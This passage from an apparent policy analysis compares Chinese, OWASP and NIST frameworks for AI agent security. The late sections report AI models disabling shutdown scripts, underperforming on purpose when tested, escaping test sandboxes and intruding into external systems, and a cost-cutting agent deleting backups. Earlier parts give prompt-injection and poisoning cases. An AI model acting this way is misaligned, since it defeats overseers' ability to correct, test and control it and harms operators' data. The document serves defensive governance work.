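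Neither account describes a specific requirement for the memory and output stages. Least privilege would still help, since an agent can't store or reveal a contract it could never read.

When retiring an agent, the operator revokes its credentials and shuts down any processes it has left running. If the studio replaces its assistant but leaves the old login active and forgets a scheduled job that pays a supplier every Friday, the payments continue and anyone who finds the login can use it.

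The approval requirement depends heavily on what counts as high risk. In a guide on Mondaq, lawyers suggest four levels for companies to use internally, from read-only assistants (L1) to agents that can significantly affect someone's money, safety or legal rights (L4). Automatic payment is L4, so the studio's assistant would be L4 even when it pays a $20 bill. The guide recommends a second authorisation for payments, deletion, bulk exports and messages to outsiders. It also tells companies to check regularly that approvers aren't approving requests without reviewing them.

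When an agent passes part of its work to another agent, the second agent's permissions must never exceed those of the first, according to 虎嗅网. If the studio's assistant asks another agent to convert an invoice from euros, that agent needs the amount and the exchange rate, but not permission to pay.

### Standards for an agent's identity

OhmyNews reports that China has already issued a standard for agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, and that Framework 3.0 extends it to the rest of the life cycle. The GB/Z prefix is used for national guidance documents, which are not compulsory. OhmyNews doesn't describe the standard's requirements or quote a reference to it in the appendix, so the connection between the standard and the framework remains unconfirmed.

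Science and Technology Daily reports that work on two industry standards for AI agents began in September 2026 under the Cybersecurity Association of China, with the payments company Ant Group taking part. One covers an agent's identity, whom it represents and what it may do, with permissions that start and end with each task. The other covers monitoring the agent while it runs. China has also begun drafting a compulsory national standard on agent safety, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

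Fu Shan, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told Science and Technology Daily that the executive's deleted e-mails revealed a deeper problem, the agent's lack of an independent identity. This is partly right, because without a separate identity for the agent, the mail server couldn't apply stricter rules to it than to its owner. But an agent with its own identity and permission to delete would have deleted the same e-mails, so someone still has to limit the agent's permissions.

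Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, told China Youth Daily that an agent can't bear legal responsibility, which falls on the people, organisations and platforms behind it. On his account, an agent's identity is meant to let investigators trace those parties. OhmyNews helpfully compares Appendix 2 to personnel management, from hiring to departure, but it goes too far in concluding that China has redefined agents as actors within an organisation instead of tools.

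### OWASP's ten agentic risks and NIST's short section

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. OWASP maps the 2026 LLM list to the agentic list because the two overlap. The agentic list covers in more detail the risks that arise when agents have memory and credentials and work with other agents.

Mondaq gives examples of several entries. An administrator's agent keeps a server login in its memory, and an ordinary user persuades it to create an unauthorised account (ASI03). Someone pollutes a medical knowledge base, one agent changes a treatment plan as a result, and a second agent spreads the change to other patients (ASI08). An AI finance assistant reads a forged invoice and recommends urgent payment, and a manager who trusts its explanation approves the transfer (ASI09). The last example is a problem for any framework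 that relies on human approval, because the manager's approval did not prevent the loss.

NIST AI 100-2 treats agents more narrowly. Section 3.5 describes them as software that repeatedly prompts a model and acts on its output. They are vulnerable to the attacks that affect other generative models, including direct and indirect prompt injection, but a hijacked agent can also run code or send data out of the system it works in. The section adds no identifiers to the index and notes that research on agent security is at an early stage.

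| OWASP entry | Framework 3.0 | NIST AI 100-2 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | Partial match: 2.2.1(a) | No counterpart |
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Partial match: 2.2.1(b) | Partial match: NISTAML.015 and .018 |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Partial match: 2.2.1(a) and (b) | Partial match: NISTAML.015, .018 and .039 |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Match: 2.2.1(a) | No counterpart |
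| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Partial match: 2.1.4(b) and 2.2.1(c) | Partial match: NISTAML.051 |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Partial match: box in 2.2.3 | Partial match: section 3.5, no identifier |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Partial match: 2.1.3(d) and 2.2.1(d) | Partial match: NISTAML.015 |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Partial match: 2.1.4(b) and 2.2.1(a) | No counterpart |
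| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Partial match: 2.2.2(d), for machines only | No counterpart |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Partial match: 2.2.2(c), for machines only | No counterpart |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Partial match: 2.1.1(d) and 2.2.3(c) | No counterpart |

The Framework's coverage is broad, but it lists people trusting a machine too much, and failures that spread through a group, only as risks of embodied AI. The medical agents and the finance assistant are software, so those entries don't cover them, and none of the four agent clauses describes what went wrong with them. Extending 2.2.2(c) and (d) to software agents would close this gap.

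The NIST column would change if it included the institute's later work. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes a blog post of 27 October 2026, which grew out of a concept paper that drew more than 600 responses. Under the post's ten design tenets, every agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions go into a record it can't alter. People become involved when the stakes are higher.

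These tenets are far closer to TC260's Appendix 2 than to NIST's own taxonomy. Both the tenets and the appendix recommend unique identities, least privilege, human involvement and revocable access. They probably overlap because both deal with the practical problem of letting an agent work inside an organisation, and the solutions depend little on whether an attacker or a mistake causes the trouble.

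NIST also separates what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. This helps defend against a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has authority into using it for them. The stranger who e-mails payment instructions to the studio is attempting this attack. Biometric Update reports NIST's view that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that stopping such attacks requires several tenets together. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology can't fully meet every tenet.

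### When the agent is the problem

TC260 also considers agents that get out of control without any attacker. The unexpected behaviour in clause 2.1.1(d) of version 3.0 includes taking permissions, deceiving testers and refusing users' instructions. An explanatory box cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue working, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real external systems to improve their scores.

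The box attributes this behaviour to "individual" models and gives no rates, so it is good evidence that such behaviour can occur but poor evidence of how often it does in ordinary use. The problem affects models from more than one country. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around the UK AI Security Institute's test sandbox in August 2026.

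Clause 2.2.3(c) covers an agent that attacks computer systems on its own initiative while pursuing a legitimate goal. The framework still classifies the wider loss of control over AI as a derivative risk. The Straits Times reports that version 2.0 added a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence as a trigger for version 1.0's loss-of-control scenario, along with a principle of preventing loss of control. That principle is clause 1.5 of version 3.0, which now specifically mentions agents whose behaviour gets out of control.

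NIST AI 100-2 does not cover these risks because it excludes failures that occur without an adversary. Clause 2.2.3(c) of China's framework closely describes the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents, while NIST's index has no identifier for it from either company's point of view. Hugging Face did face an outside attacker, but an intrusion into ordinary computer systems belongs in a conventional security taxonomy. OpenAI faced no adversary because the agents were its own.

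OWASP's Rogue Agents entry (ASI10) covers some of the cases between the two. It defines rogue agents as malicious or compromised agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope, and it focuses on the harmful behaviour after it begins, not on the intrusion that may have started it. Read strictly, "malicious or compromised" suggests an attacker, but one of OWASP's examples has none. In that example, an agent assigned to reduce cloud costs finds that deleting backups is the most effective way to do so, and deletes them.

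Four cases test how much the entry covers.

- **An agent reads a poisoned web page and continues to leak files after the page is gone.** ASI10 covers the continuing leak. NIST covers the injection that started it (NISTAML.015), and TC260 covers the hijacked goal in 2.2.1(b).
- **The cost-cutting agent deletes the backups.** ASI10 covers this, as does TC260 under 2.1.1(d) if the deletion broke a rule, or 2.2.1(b) if the agent misunderstood its task. NIST doesn't.
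- **A model hides its abilities from testers before release.** Clause 2.1.1(d) names this behaviour. ASI10 mentions deception, but it concerns agents at work in an organisation, so it covers the case only loosely.
- **A future AI competes with humanity for control.** Only TC260 lists this, and no company could manage such a risk by securing its own agents.

ASI10 therefore fills the gap for misbehaviour that an operator can observe and stop. OWASP's remedies include isolating agents, keeping records the agents can't alter, and having a way to shut them down and revoke their credentials. China's May 2026 policy on agents, which names "operational loss of control" as a risk, contains similar measures. According to Outlook India, under the policy developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision.

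These remedies work only if the agent can't reach the controls. The executive sent the order to stop through the agent itself, and the order failed. A shutdown script that the agent can edit is little better. The studio's owner is safer because the bank keeps the payment limits in settings the assistant can't access.

Permissions offer much less protection against a model that deceives its testers. The model needs no extra access to give a worse answer than it could, and the harm comes later, when people use the test results to decide what access to give it.
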